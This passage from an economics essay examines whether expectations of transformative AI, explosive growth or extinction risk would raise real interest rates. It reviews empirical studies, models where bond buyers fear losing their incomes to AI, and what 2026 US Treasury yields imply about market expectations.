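These are also correlations. A recession scare, for example, could lower growth forecasts and real yields together. To test whether growth expectations cause the change in yields, Chow and colleagues used patents. Kogan and colleagues (2017) had valued American patents by how much the owner's share price rose on news of the patent. A wave of valuable patents should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to central banks, so a rise in real rates afterwards would point to growth as the cause. The 2023 paper describes this test but marks its results as in progress, so it gives no coefficient to compare with the others. A later version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), claims that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term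 real rates. Andrews and Farboodi describe the 2026 version's findings more cautiously, as positive correlations.

### Studies that find a weak link or none

Andrews and Farboodi also list earlier studies that found a modest or negative relationship, including Hamilton and colleagues (2016), Borio and colleagues (2017), and the two below.

Lunsford and West (2019), in *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of US Safe Real Rates*, compared US real rates with more than 30 possible influences, using annual data mostly from 1890 to 2016. Real rates were higher when total hours worked grew faster, and lower when more of the population was aged 40 to 64, an age at which people save a lot. Both results fit standard theory. But they did not find that real rates were higher when productivity grew faster. This is a problem for predictions that AI will raise real rates, because AI would make people richer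 mainly by raising productivity.

In *Longrun Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates*, Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2024) used data going back to the fourteenth century. They found that real rates have trended downwards since the Renaissance, and that productivity and population have diverged from them over the long run. The only consistent turning points were the Black Death and the government defaults of 1557, and the evidence for one in 1981 was much weaker.

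Real rates fell between 1400 and the early twentieth century even though world growth rose about tenfold, on Davidson's figures, which is a serious problem for the simple theory. Part of the extra growth came from population, but growth in output per person also rose from almost nothing to around 2% a year in the richest countries. With σ at 1, that should have added about two points to the real rate.

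### Why the studies disagree

Past real interest rates are hard to measure, partly because inflation-linked bonds are recent. The United States first issued them in 1997. For earlier years, researchers have to subtract an estimate of expected inflation from a nominal yield, and they usually make that estimate by projecting past inflation forward. Chow and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an example from September 2023. American consumer prices were 3.7% higher than a year earlier, but inflation was falling fast and professional forecasters expected 2.7%. For a one-year bond yielding 5.5%, the first figure gives a real rate of 1.8% and the second gives 2.8%. That one-point error is as large as the effect the researchers are looking for.

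Default risk distorts the older records too. Schmelzing's earlier estimates show real rates jumping during the Napoleonic wars, and Chow and colleagues suspect that lenders feared they would not be repaid. If governments became safer borrowers over the centuries, the yields on their debt would have fallen even if the risk-free rate had not. People may also have become more patient, which would lower the risk-free rate at any level of growth.

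The third difference is the length of the loan. Suppose inflation is 2%, the neutral real rate is 1%, and the central bank raises its short-term rate from 3% to 5% for two years. If all prices and wages could change at once, inflation would also rise by two points and the real rate would stay at 1%. But because companies change prices and employers renegotiate wages only from time to time, inflation stays near 2%, the real rate rises to 3%, and the economy slows. Data from those two years will therefore show high short-term real rates alongside low growth.

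A real rate of 3% slows the economy when it is above the neutral rate. If people expected faster growth and the neutral rate were also 3%, the same real rate would not. Since nobody can observe the neutral rate, a sample of short-term rates mixes the two cases.

The central bank's temporary rate changes affect a ten-year yield much less than a short-term rate. If the central bank raises the short-term rate from 1% to 3% for two years, the average over ten years is 1.4%, an increase of only 0.4 points. But if people expect one more point of growth for the whole decade, the ten-year yield rises by a full point when σ is 1. Hamilton and colleagues studied the real federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the Federal Reserve steers, where the business cycle has the strongest effect. Rogoff and colleagues, however, used long maturities, so the length of the loan cannot explain their results.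 Unless default, inflation or patience explains those findings, we have to accept them.

Monetary policy may also affect real rates for much longer than a business cycle. Nagel (2026), in *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences*, argues that people base their long-run inflation expectations on the inflation they have lived through. After a long bout of high inflation, the central bank has to keep real rates high for many years so that inflation stays low enough to bring expectations down. Nagel attributes a large share of the slow movements in real rates to this process. If he is right, part of the joint fall in real yields and growth since the 1990s is a coincidence, and using ten-year bonds does not fully remove the effect of monetary policy.

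Inflation-linked bonds are the better guide to the direction of the effect because they measure the real rate directly. The long histories give reason for caution about its size, since other forces can outweigh a change of one or two percentage points in growth. Economists cannot always identify those forces even as they happen. Christensen and Rudebusch, for example, still call the one-percentage-point rise in the neutral rate since 2020 a puzzle.

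### Mortality and saving

In theory, a 1% yearly risk of extinction also adds one percentage point to the real interest rate. Nobody has tested this, because there is no record of how extinction risk has changed. The closest evidence concerns people who learn that they themselves are likely to live longer, or die sooner, than they thought.

Much of the evidence on how life expectancy affects saving and investment comes from health studies. A new AIDS treatment reached some parts of Malawi before others, and Baranov and Kohler (2018) found that the resulting gain in life expectancy led people to save more and spend more on education. Ciancio and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with Malawians aged 45 and over who were too pessimistic about their chances of survival. Those who received accurate information invested more in farming and livestock. In the United States, Oster, Shoulson and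 Dorsey (2013) studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that cuts life expectancy to about 60. Those who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

The effect also appears across whole populations. In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009) found that each extra year of life expectancy for women raised schooling by about 0.11 years, or 3%.

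People seem to invest less in a future they may not live to see. But most of these studies measure schooling or farm investment rather than lending, and none estimates an effect on market interest rates, which don't change when one sick person stops saving.

Nuclear war is closer to a risk that everybody shares. Russett and Slemrod (1993) used a 1990 survey that asked 431 Americans how likely they thought a nuclear war was in the next ten years, and whether they had added to their savings or drawn them down. Those who thought war more likely saved less. Chow and colleagues' 2023 paper reports this result backwards, but their earlier post has it right, and the study's title begins *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. Slemrod (1990) found the same pattern across 19 rich countries in the 1980s. Where the share of people who thought a world war was likely was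 10 percentage points higher, the private saving rate was about four points lower.

Chow and colleagues give these results little weight. The second result seems to come from three unusual countries, and a comparison over time, which combines different survey questions, looked like noise to them. People who expect a war may also differ from their neighbours in income or age. And a nuclear war, unlike extinction, would probably leave survivors with a use for their savings.

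### Growth of 10% or more

None of this evidence shows what happens to market interest rates when growth is near 10% a year. Japan after the Second World War and China after 1980 grew about that fast for long periods, but their governments controlled interest rates. Chow and colleagues suggested looking for better evidence in China and the fast-growing East Asian economies, if someone could find a credible measure of real rates there.

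Any use of the coefficients for transformative AI is therefore extrapolation. For their main survey estimates, Chow and colleagues left out cases in which the ten-year growth forecast moved by more than half a point between surveys, though including them did not change the signs. A rise in growth from 2% to 30% is more than fifty times that half-point limit. The average coefficient of 0.53 would imply a rise of about 15 points in the real rate, the lowest estimate based on changes would imply 6 points, and the highest 28. We can't tell from the data which of these is right, or whether the relationship stays linear over so large a change.

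Growth of 5% requires less extrapolation, but it is still well outside the experience of rich countries in these samples. The same three coefficients imply that real rates would rise by 1.6 points on average, with a range from 0.7 to 3. At the average, real rates would rise about half as much as growth, so r minus g would eventually fall by about 1.4 points. If real rates rise one for one with growth, as CBO's workbook implies, r minus g would not fall.

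## Why AI growth might not raise interest rates

The Ramsey rule treats the whole economy as one household, so it uses the growth of everyone's combined spending. But bond buyers care about how much they themselves will have to spend when the bond pays out. If AI makes the country much richer but bond buyers expect to be poorer, they will want to save more, and the interest rate can fall. The rate can also stay low if people's wants grow as fast as their incomes.

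### Growth that goes to other people

Suppose workers spend 60 this year and the owners of AI companies spend 40, for a total of 100. Next year total spending grows by 11%, but AI takes over many of the workers' tasks, so workers spend 57 and owners spend 54. As before, ρ is 1% and σ is 1.

Workers expect their spending to fall by 5%. By the formula for a household's best plan, 1 + r equals 1.01 × 0.95, or about 0.96, so they would accept a bond that paid back 96 cents on the dollar. Owners expect to spend 35% more and would not lend for less than 36%. The interest rate therefore depends on who trades bonds:

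| Who trades bonds | Spending this year | Spending next year | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers only | 60 | 57 | −4% |
| Both groups, freely | 100 | 111 | 12% |
| Owners only | 40 | 54 | 36% |

If the two groups can trade, owners will borrow at any rate below 36% and workers will lend at any rate above −4%. They trade until both groups expect their spending to grow by 11%, which gives the same 12% rate as the Ramsey rule. A loan of 4.3 from workers to owners is enough to reach this point. So unequal gains lower the interest rate only if something also stops the owners from borrowing.

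Over longer periods, a lot could stop workers and owners from sharing growth through lending. If workers' spending fell by 5% a year for ten years while total spending grew by 11% a year, and both groups planned only for that period, workers would have to lend almost half of their first-year spending to share the growth evenly. Owners would have to promise repayment from the distant profits of companies they may not have founded yet. Few lenders would accept that promise, and nobody knows today who most of the owners will be.

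The bottom row of the table matters because many workers have no savings. If they hold no bonds, directly or through a pension fund, the owners set the rate, and unequal growth pushes it far above the Ramsey figure.

In Maresca's 2026 model, whose abstract appeared on Marginal Revolution, the risk-free rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Yields dip slightly at every maturity, even if AI spreads very fast. The model's households differ from one another, and in models of this kind, as in Werning's benchmark, the people most eager to save set the interest rate. Households that may lose their wages to AI are likely to be among them.

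Interest rates can stay low even if such a household is not certain to lose. Suppose a worker has a 90% chance of sharing fully in growth of 11% and a 10% chance of losing half their income. With σ at 1, and before impatience is counted, an extra dollar next year is worth about 90 cents today to the worker in the good case and two dollars in the bad case. The probability-weighted average is $1.01, which offsets the worker's 1% impatience, so the interest rate is about zero even though the worker's spending is expected to grow by almost 5%.

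In the 2026 model, the equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%. Because the safe rate is near zero, the expected return on shares is above 20%. Capital earns a high return, as we would expect in a boom, but only for investors who accept the risk. A government that borrows at the safe rate would not pay the equity premium.

Uncertainty about the economy as a whole could explain much of this result. If shares pay out in line with the spending of the people who price bonds, that spending is lognormally distributed, and σ is 1, then the precautionary term in the Ramsey rule is half the equity premium. Raising the premium from 6% to 20% lowers the safe rate by seven percentage points, while the extra growth raises it by nine. The premium would have to reach 24% to offset the extra growth, so either it goes well above 20% or some of the fall comes from differences between households.

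Other work supports the idea that such differences hold rates down. *General equilibrium in a heterogeneous-agent incomplete-market economy with many consumption goods*, a 2019 theory paper, proves that the interest rate falls when households' uninsurable incomes become riskier, provided that people can readily substitute one good for another. In ordinary times, the standard formula gives a real short-term rate of about 3.2%, but the average since the Second World War has been 1% to 2%. *Short-horizon Duesenberry Equilibrium* (2026) closes this gap by letting people differ in how patient they are, which strengthens precautionary saving.

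### Owners who save more as they grow richer

If only owners trade bonds, fast growth should raise interest rates a lot, but it might not if owners want to save a larger share of their money as they get richer. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) builds a model on this idea. In the model, workers own nothing and spend their whole wage. Owners value wealth itself as well as what they spend, so their saving rises with their wealth. Straub (2019) similarly found that richer households spend less of each extra dollar.

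Once the economy has settled down and stopped growing, the real interest rate in the model is:

r = ρ / (1 + θW)

W is the owners' wealth and θ (theta) measures how strongly they want to hold it. If θ is zero, the interest rate equals ρ however rich the owners are, but if θ is positive, the rate falls as their wealth rises.

The model has two stable steady states, one with little AI and one with a lot. With Caballero's illustrative parameters, moving from the first to the second raises the capital stock by a third and output by about 11%. Wages rise by about 3.5%, and the workers' share of income falls from 67% to 62%. Owners' wealth rises from 1.30 to 1.74, and with ρ at 7% and θ at 1, the interest rate falls from 3.0% to 2.6%. The example is not an estimate of what AI will do, but it shows that the interest rate can fall only slightly even when the workers' share falls substantially.

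The interest rate rises during the move to a higher level of capital. Investors who price shares correctly would never start this move, because the returns at the low level of capital do not justify it. Caballero therefore assumes investors are too optimistic at first and believe AI capital will earn five percentage points a year more than it does. They bid up share prices, companies invest heavily, and the interest rate rises to match the return investors think they are getting.

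The optimism fades as the results come in. If it lasts until the capital stock has grown by about 11%, the owners' extra saving can support the new capital without the optimism. If it fades sooner, share prices crash and the economy returns to where it began, with a 3.0% interest rate. The optimism takes twenty years to halve in the successful example and one year in the failed one.

A long-term yield reflects the average short-term rate investors expect during the boom and after it. If the boom added two points to short-term rates for ten years and the economy then settled at the lower long-run rate, today's thirty-year yield would be about a third of a point higher than without AI. Caballero interprets the fall in long-term yields around major AI releases as news about the economy after the boom. This interpretation requires investors to expect a short or mild boom.

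The main weakness of this argument is that its final state has no growth. While owners' spending is growing, the interest rate equals ρ, minus θ times their spending, plus the growth rate of their spending. In the example, the θ term lowers the rate by only half a percentage point between the two steady states, so lasting growth of half a percent a year would cancel the whole decline.

Very fast growth would eventually change this. If owners' spending grew by 30% a year, the saving term would grow at the same rate and outweigh the growth term after about eight years. This happens only because the model assumes that each extra dollar of wealth is as satisfying as the last, while each extra dollar of spending is less satisfying. Nobody knows whether that would still be true for people a thousand times richer than today.

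*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) also has a scenario that combines growth with a lower return on investment. AI raises productivity, households save more, and total consumption rises. The larger capital stock then lowers the return. The paper again compares economies that have finished adjusting, so the result provides little information about rates while growth is under way.

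### Insurance against being replaced

AI could lower the safe interest rate by being a rare disaster for some people, even if the economy as a whole booms. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models this case. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write all of the paper except the preface and most of an appendix. The preface lists some mistakes, including a proposition that holds only if there is no extinction risk, but the pricing formula is standard.

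In each year of the model there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. Total consumption then rises by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, leaving the household with 25% less to spend. The gains go to owners of private stakes in AI companies, such as founders and early investors, and the household cannot buy those stakes. It can buy publicly traded AI shares, whose dividends grow faster than the economy after a singularity. Investors pay more for these shares because they partly offset the household's loss. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, AI shares sell for 26.5 times dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. If one singularity in five causes extinction, these ratios fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because the shares offer no protection against extinction.

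Chen prices only shares, but the same assumptions imply a safe interest rate. The household's σ is 0.25, so an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to the household after its spending falls by 25%.

| Expectation | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| No singularity | 12.8% |
| 1% yearly chance, household's spending falls by 25% | 10.4% |
| 1% yearly chance, everyone's spending rises by 50% | 13.7% |

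All three rates are unrealistically high because σ is so low, but the differences between them are informative. The same boom lowers the rate by 2.4 percentage points if the household loses and raises it by 0.9 points if everyone gains. Extinction risk pushes the rate up, but in this example the rate would rise overall only if more than about two thirds of singularities ended in extinction.

Government policy could also reverse the result. Chen considers a bigger singularity, in which output rises tenfold and the household's spending halves. If this singularity has a 0.5% chance of happening each year and leads to extinction in one case out of twenty, the safe rate falls from 12.8% to 5.3%. The result changes if people expect the government to tax the owners' gains at 30% and give the money to households. Even if 27% of the money is wasted, the household's spending rises to 3.5 times its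 old level instead of halving, and the safe rate is about 13.3%, higher than without AI. Investors who trust the government to share the gains would therefore want a higher yield on its bonds than investors who do not.

Chen's result and Maresca's 2026 result are hard to combine. Maresca's equity premium of more than 20% means that shares do badly when the people who price them are short of money. Chen's AI shares do well at those times, so people accept a lower return on them. If the stock market insured workers well against losing their jobs to AI, they would have less need for bonds. That insurance is probably poor for most people, because a typical worker's future wages are worth far more than his or her savings.

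A household that loses from AI also probably doesn't set the price of shares, because wealthy people own most shares and many of them would gain. Chen assumes that the winners are kept out of the public market, and suggests thinking of them as future founders who do not own anything yet. This assumption makes more sense for a sudden change that creates new companies than for one that mostly enriches today's large technology firms, whose shareholders can already borrow and sell bonds.

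### New goods, status and habit

A different objection applies even if everyone shares equally in growth. The Ramsey rule assumes that people who spend more care less about an extra dollar. This is plausible if they buy more of the same things, but it may not hold if there are also new things to buy, a case the economists Philip Trammell and Paul Scanlon have studied.

Take a household that spends $50,000 a year on 100 kinds of goods, or $500 on each. If its spending doubles and it buys the same goods, it spends $1,000 on each, and with σ at 1 an extra dollar is worth half as much. If there are also twice as many kinds of goods, it still spends $500 on each, and an extra dollar is worth as much as before. With n for the yearly growth in the number of goods, the rule becomes:

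r = ρ + (g − n)/σ

When ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 30% a year with no new goods gives an interest rate of 31%. If the number of goods grows by 15% a year, the rate is 16%, and if it grows by 30%, the rate is 1%. The rate could be even lower, because someone who expects a medicine in 2040 that adds ten healthy years to life might value a dollar in 2040 more than a dollar today, despite being much richer by then.

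This argument holds only if people want to spend a lot on the new goods and the goods arrive as fast as incomes grow. A cheap new product does little to keep extra income valuable, however good it is, because people soon have all they want of it. AI would raise both g and n if it invented expensive medical treatments, but only g if it just made existing goods cheaper.

Past data are consistent with new goods offsetting part of the effect of growth on interest rates. In the surveys of forecasters that Chow and colleagues used, each extra point of expected growth went with a real rate about half a point higher. With σ at 1, this would fit the number of goods growing about half as fast as spending. But a σ of 1.9 and no new goods would give the same figure, so the data don't show which explanation is right. New goods would also help explain why real rates fell over the centuries in which growth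 rose.

If people mainly want to spend more than their neighbours, the effect of growth on the interest rate depends on how they measure the gap. If they care about the gap in dollars, spending $500 more than the neighbours is worth the same to them whether the neighbours spend $50,000 or $100,000, so growth does not affect the rate. If they care about the gap as a percentage, the same $500 puts them 1% ahead in the first case and only 0.5% ahead in the second. An extra dollar then loses half its value when everyone's spending doubles, and the rate rises one for one with growth, whatever the value of σ. The percentage version seems more realistic, since a $500 watch impresses fewer people in a richer town, so status is a weak reason to expect low rates.

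Habit, by contrast, can raise interest rates temporarily. Suppose people get satisfaction only from spending above 80% of what they spent last year. If a household's spending has been growing by 2% a year and is now 100, it spends about 22 above its habit. If it spends 130 next year, it will be 50 above its habit, or 2.3 times as much, so the one-year interest rate would be about 134%, compared with 31% without habit. After the first year, habit grows as fast as spending, and the rate returns to 31% for as long as growth stays at 30%.

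But habit also makes households fear losses more. If spending dropped to 90 instead, the household would have only 10 above its habit, and an extra dollar would be worth more than twice as much to it as before. Without the habit, the dollar would be worth just 11% more. Households with strong habits would therefore save heavily against even a small chance of losing their jobs. Habit strengthens whichever effect is already there, so it doesn't by itself determine whether interest rates rise or fall.

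### A race for wealth

People who worry about losing their wages to AI might buy capital instead of safe bonds. Maresca (2025) assumes that transformative AI replaces all human labour when it arrives, and that the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of this AI labour depends on how much capital it owns on that date, and in the main case the share is proportional to its capital. Productivity growth also jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year in the model.

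Each household therefore has a reason to save beyond the ordinary return. But all households are the same, so they all save more and nobody gets ahead. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. He uses two forecasts of when the technology will arrive, one from Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and one from the forecasting site Metaculus. The Metaculus forecast puts more weight on the next few years.

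| Forecast | One-year rate, no race | One-year rate, race | Thirty-year rate, no race | Thirty-year rate, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.1% | 9.9% | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus | 3.1% | 16.3% | 5.7% | 12.5% |

If richer households get a more than proportional share, rates are higher, but not by much. Even in the most extreme case Maresca tries, one-year rates are 10.9% and 18.5%.

Interest rates rise because households cut their spending to buy capital, which makes a dollar to spend today so valuable to them that they will give it up for a bond only if the bond pays a lot. Meanwhile, the ordinary return on capital falls as capital accumulates. If the bond rate fell too, every household would try to borrow without limit to buy capital and gain a larger share of AI labour.

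The saving in the model is implausible. Households begin by saving about 80% of output, which Maresca himself calls extreme. Without the race, they save less because they expect to be rich, and they run down their capital for the first five to twelve years. The model also fixes the total amount of AI labour, so one household's gain is another's loss. In practice, more saving would pay for more data centres and therefore more AI labour.

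A bigger problem is the assumption that only capital counts in the race. Someone with a million dollars in Treasuries could presumably sell them and buy a stake in AI, so bonds should count for something. If they counted as much as capital, people would want them for the same reason, and the bond rate would not have to exceed the return on capital. Both would fall as households saved more. The race would then lower interest rates, so the model's main result depends on an assumption that is easy to doubt.

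### Which assumption decides the sign

In most of these models, the direction of the interest rate depends on whether the people who buy bonds expect AI to make them poorer than they would be without it. In the two-group example, the rate without AI would be about 3%, with everyone's spending growing by 2%. For the rate to rise above that, the workers' spending has to go from 60 to more than 61.2, which takes 1.2 of the 11 extra units, or about a ninth of the gains. Bond buyers can therefore gain much less than the owners of AI and still push rates up, as long as they are fairly sure of doing better than they would have without it.

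The condition that people be fairly sure of higher incomes is the harder one to meet. A one-in-ten chance of losing half of one's income was enough to bring the rate down to zero despite 11% growth in all the other cases. For this fear to lower rates, it has to come from people who hold bonds, and those who gain from AI have to be unable to borrow from them. These conditions are more likely to hold if AI suddenly replaces most human labour than if it raises growth to 3% or 5% while most people keep their jobs. The standard prediction that growth raises rates is therefore less reliable for explosive growth, where the predicted rise is largest, than for moderate growth.

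Unlike the others, the new-goods argument does not require anyone to lose. Rates would stay low even in a country that shared its gains equally, if AI created things worth buying as quickly as it raised incomes.

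## What today's level of bond yields says about expectations of AI

If bond buyers fear losing their incomes to AI, real interest rates can stay low even with fast growth ahead. The usual argument from bond yields leaves out this possibility. It uses the standard result that expecting explosive growth or extinction raises long-term real yields today to infer investors' beliefs from current yields.

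### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises:

1. If investors expected transformative AI within the life of a long bond, the bond's real yield would be far above normal.
2. Long-term real yields are not far above normal.
3. Financial markets use the available information well.

The first two premises imply that investors do not expect transformative AI soon. If the third also holds, it probably isn't coming soon, because well-informed people with money at stake don't expect it. Anyone who accepts the first two premises but is sure that transformative AI is close has to reject the third. If they are right, long bonds are overpriced and investors can profit by betting against them.

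Chow and colleagues made the argument in this form in their January 2023 post. The thirty-year US real yield had ended 2022 at 1.6%, after averaging 0.7% over the year and dipping below zero as late as March. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. Their model gave a thirty-year real yield of around 6% when they used a published forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. They concluded that real yields were far too low for investors to be expecting it within ten years. They suggested that readers who thought the market was wrong could borrow cheaply and spend the money on good causes now, or bet that real yields would rise. They roughly estimated that, if the market was wrong, investors could make $1 trillion in US Treasuries alone. They considered this the best outside evidence on AI timing, but only one of several models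 that people should weigh.

Halperin restated the argument in the Mercatus Center interview of 31 March 2026, when the thirty-year real yield was 2.75%. He said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years, but within historical norms and far below what it would be if investors believed what many people in San Francisco believe about AI. His conclusion was narrower than the 2023 one. He took yields as evidence against growth of 30% in the next five or ten years, and perhaps the next twenty, but said growth of 5% would be hard to detect in them. He thought the fight against inflation probably explained why long-term rates had risen by three or four percentage points since the worst of the pandemic.

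### Where yields stand now

On 2 December 2026, the ten-year Treasury yield was 5.07% and the ten-year real yield was 2.91% (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). Four days later, the real yield was 2.95% (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). The Treasury's own daily series gave similar figures for 16 November, with a nominal yield of 5.12% and a real yield of 2.92% (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026). Small differences between sources are normal. The official yields are based on price quotations that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York collects at about 3:30 each afternoon, not on completed trades (U.S. Treasury, *Daily Treasury Rates*, 2026).

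A year earlier, the ten-year real yield was 1.85% and the nominal yield was 4.11%. The real yield has since risen slightly more than the nominal yield, so breakeven inflation has fallen from about 2.3% to 2.2%. Most of the rise in the real yield came after the spring. Its monthly average went from 2.04% in May to 2.64% in September, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026).

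The thirty-year real yield averaged 2.62% in March and 2.66% in April, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). The thirty-year nominal yield was 5.295% on 23 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). If investors expect about the same inflation over thirty years as over ten, the thirty-year real yield is now about 3.1%.

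Premise 2 is therefore weaker than it was in 2023, when the ten-year real yield was 1.6%. The line that Chow and colleagues fitted to past yields and growth implies growth of 2.6% a year at that yield and about 4% at today's 2.91%. They warned against taking the line seriously, and things other than growth expectations could have raised yields since then. Still, a real yield near 3% is far below the 16% to 31% that the Ramsey rule associates with growth of 30%.

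### How little a small probability adds

Bond yields are a less clear signal of AI expectations than the large gap between 3% and 31% suggests. Suppose the real interest rate stays at 3% without AI, but with AI it rises to 31% after fifteen years, when explosive growth begins. Consider a bond that makes a single inflation-adjusted payment of $1,000 in thirty years. With continuous compounding, it costs $407 today if investors are certain that AI will never arrive, and $6 if they are certain that it will. Investors who are unsure will pay an average of the two prices, weighted by the probabilities they assign to each case.

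| Chance of explosive growth from year 15 | Price of the bond today | Thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $407 | 3.0% |
| 10% | $367 | 3.35% |
| 25% | $306 | 3.9% |
| 50% | $206 | 5.3% |
| 90% | $46 | 10.3% |
| 100% | $6 | 17.0% |

A 10% chance of transformative AI within thirty years adds at most 0.35 percentage points to the yield on a thirty-year bond. In the worst case for the bond, the payment is worthless if AI arrives, so a 10% chance lowers the price by at most 10%. Spread over thirty years, that is 0.35 points a year. This limit holds for any growth rate and any value of σ. It also holds for extinction, since a 10% chance that everyone dies within thirty years gives the bond a price of $366 and the same 3.35% yield.

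The yield would reach double digits only if people were almost certain of transformative AI growth. Raising the probability from 0% to 50% adds 2.3 percentage points to the yield, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds almost seven.

An observer who tries to work out the probability from the yield has a further problem, because nobody knows what the yield would be without AI. Estimates of the neutral rate differ by more than two percentage points. If the thirty-year real yield is 3.1%, and if all of the excess over its normal level is due to AI, the implied probability depends on the normal level as follows:

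| Thirty-year real yield without AI | Implied chance of explosive growth from year 15 |
|---|---|
| 3.0% | 3% |
| 2.5% | 17% |
| 2.0% | 29% |
| 1.5% | 39% |

Shorter bonds are more informative about the near future. If explosive growth had a 50% chance of starting in year five, the ten-year real yield in the same model would be 7.7%. If the normal level is 2%, today's 2.91% is consistent with a chance of about 12%. Yields are therefore good evidence against explosive growth being likely within five years, but poor evidence on whether its chance in the 2040s is 10% or 25%. Both conclusions assume that growth raises rates in the standard way. In the models where bond buyers fear being replaced, even a high probability of explosive growth might not show up in yields.

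### Why yields rose in 2026

The ten-year real yield rose by about one percentage point in a year. A 10% chance of explosive growth in the 2040s could not explain a rise that large. Analysts have offered at least four other reasons: inflation and the Federal Reserve's response to it, borrowing by technology firms, fear about government debt, and ordinary optimism about growth.

Yields have risen most at short maturities. Over the year to 2 December, the two-year yield rose by 1.34 points and the ten-year yield by 0.96. Since a ten-year yield is roughly an average of expected short-term rates, expected rates for years three to ten must have risen by almost 0.9 points on average. The thirty-year yield rose by only about 0.6 points in the year to 23 November, which suggests that rates for years 11 to 30 rose by half a point or less. If investors had recently come to expect explosive growth in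 the 2040s, the distant rates would have risen most.

This fits the Federal Reserve explanation best. Consumer prices in July were 3.4% higher than a year earlier, according to the charting website US Treasury Yield Curve. The Fed raised its short-term rate by a quarter of a point in September and kept it at 3.75% to 4% in October. In early December, traders put the chance of another rise that month at about 93%. CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out* attributed the September bond sell-off to worries about inflation and the rate rises it might require.

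Breakeven inflation has hardly moved, though, so investors do not seem to think that inflation will stay high. They seem to expect the Fed to bring it down with higher real rates. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, showed that most of the rise in the ten-year yield between 27 February, just before the war with Iran began, and late September was in the real yield. A two-year tightening would not be enough to explain that rise, because raising rates by 1.34 points for two years adds less than 0.3 points to a ten-year yield. Something must also have raised the rates investors expect after that, or the premium they ask for.

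The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models that split the ten-year Treasury yield into expected short-term rates and a term premium. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reports that in two of them, ACM and CR, higher expected short-term rates account for nearly all of the yield's rise between 31 December 2025 and 16 October 2026. In the third, KW, a higher term premium accounts for slightly less than half. Lawler inferred that the market's estimate of the neutral rate had risen above the median forecast of the Fed's policymakers. He noted that expected real rates began to climb at about the time AI companies' borrowing needs surged, although the timing does not show that one caused the other.

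#### Borrowing by technology firms

In Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher*, the investment adviser Blaine Townsend argued that borrowing by technology firms is one cause of higher bond yields. The firms are issuing bonds to fund part of an estimated $5 trillion of spending by 2030, and investors who buy their long bonds have less money for Treasuries. According to Marcuard Family Office's *AI as a Macro Force*, the investment firm Apollo estimated in May that about half of this year's bond issuance by companies with good credit ratings was related to AI.

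This effect of AI on interest rates would differ from the one in the 2023 argument, because data centres can pay for themselves with far less than explosive growth. It would also fade once the firms had finished building, so it should raise rates for the next few years more than rates in the 2040s, which is roughly how yields have moved.

#### A premium for fiscal risk

In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, the economist Brooks (2026) thinks instead that investors are asking for extra yield because US public debt is growing out of control. He points out that companies' borrowing relative to their saving is far below its level in the technology bubble of the early 2000s, while the government's is large by historical standards. He also notes that long-term yields are now higher than before the 2007–09 financial crisis.

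Large deficits can help explain why yields are high, but they are not new, so they do not by themselves explain why yields rose so much in 2026. For deficits to explain the rise, investors would have to have become less tolerant of them. We would expect that change to appear mainly in the term premium, and two of Lawler's three models show almost no change there. But the models are weak evidence because they have to estimate what investors expect short-term rates to be in ten years, and a lasting fear about debt could easily show up in those estimates as a lasting rise in expected rates.

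### Two AI sell-offs

If hopes for AI have raised yields, bad news about AI should lower them. Investors had two scares in the autumn of 2026, and yields behaved differently each time.

In mid-October, the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell below 80 cents on the dollar. The research firm Gartner estimated that data centre operators would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by 2030 to earn a healthy return, against projected revenue of $3.6 trillion. On 15 October the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 9 basis points to 5.10%, even though two higher-than-expected inflation reports would normally have raised it. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, took this as support for the view that the earlier rise in yields had mostly reflected strong growth. The thirty-year yield fell by almost 10 basis points, its largest one-day fall in a year (Morningstar,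 *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.427%*, 2026).

The next sell-off came in the week of the US midterm elections in early November, when investors worried about tighter permits and regulation for data centres. Two-year and ten-year yields fell. Brooks looked at the ten-year rate ten years ahead, the rate investors can lock in today for a ten-year loan starting in 2036. It is calculated from the prices of ten-year and twenty-year bonds and leaves out interest rates over the next decade. This rate did not fall, and Brooks concluded that fear about the public debt, rather than AI, had been holding long yields up.

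Brooks also looked at the market's response to the jobs report on 6 November. Employers had added 165,000 jobs against a forecast of 70,000, and the two-year yield rose by 5 basis points, somewhat more than it usually does after a surprise of that size. He argued that the sell-off should have muted this response if investors had thought US growth depended on AI.

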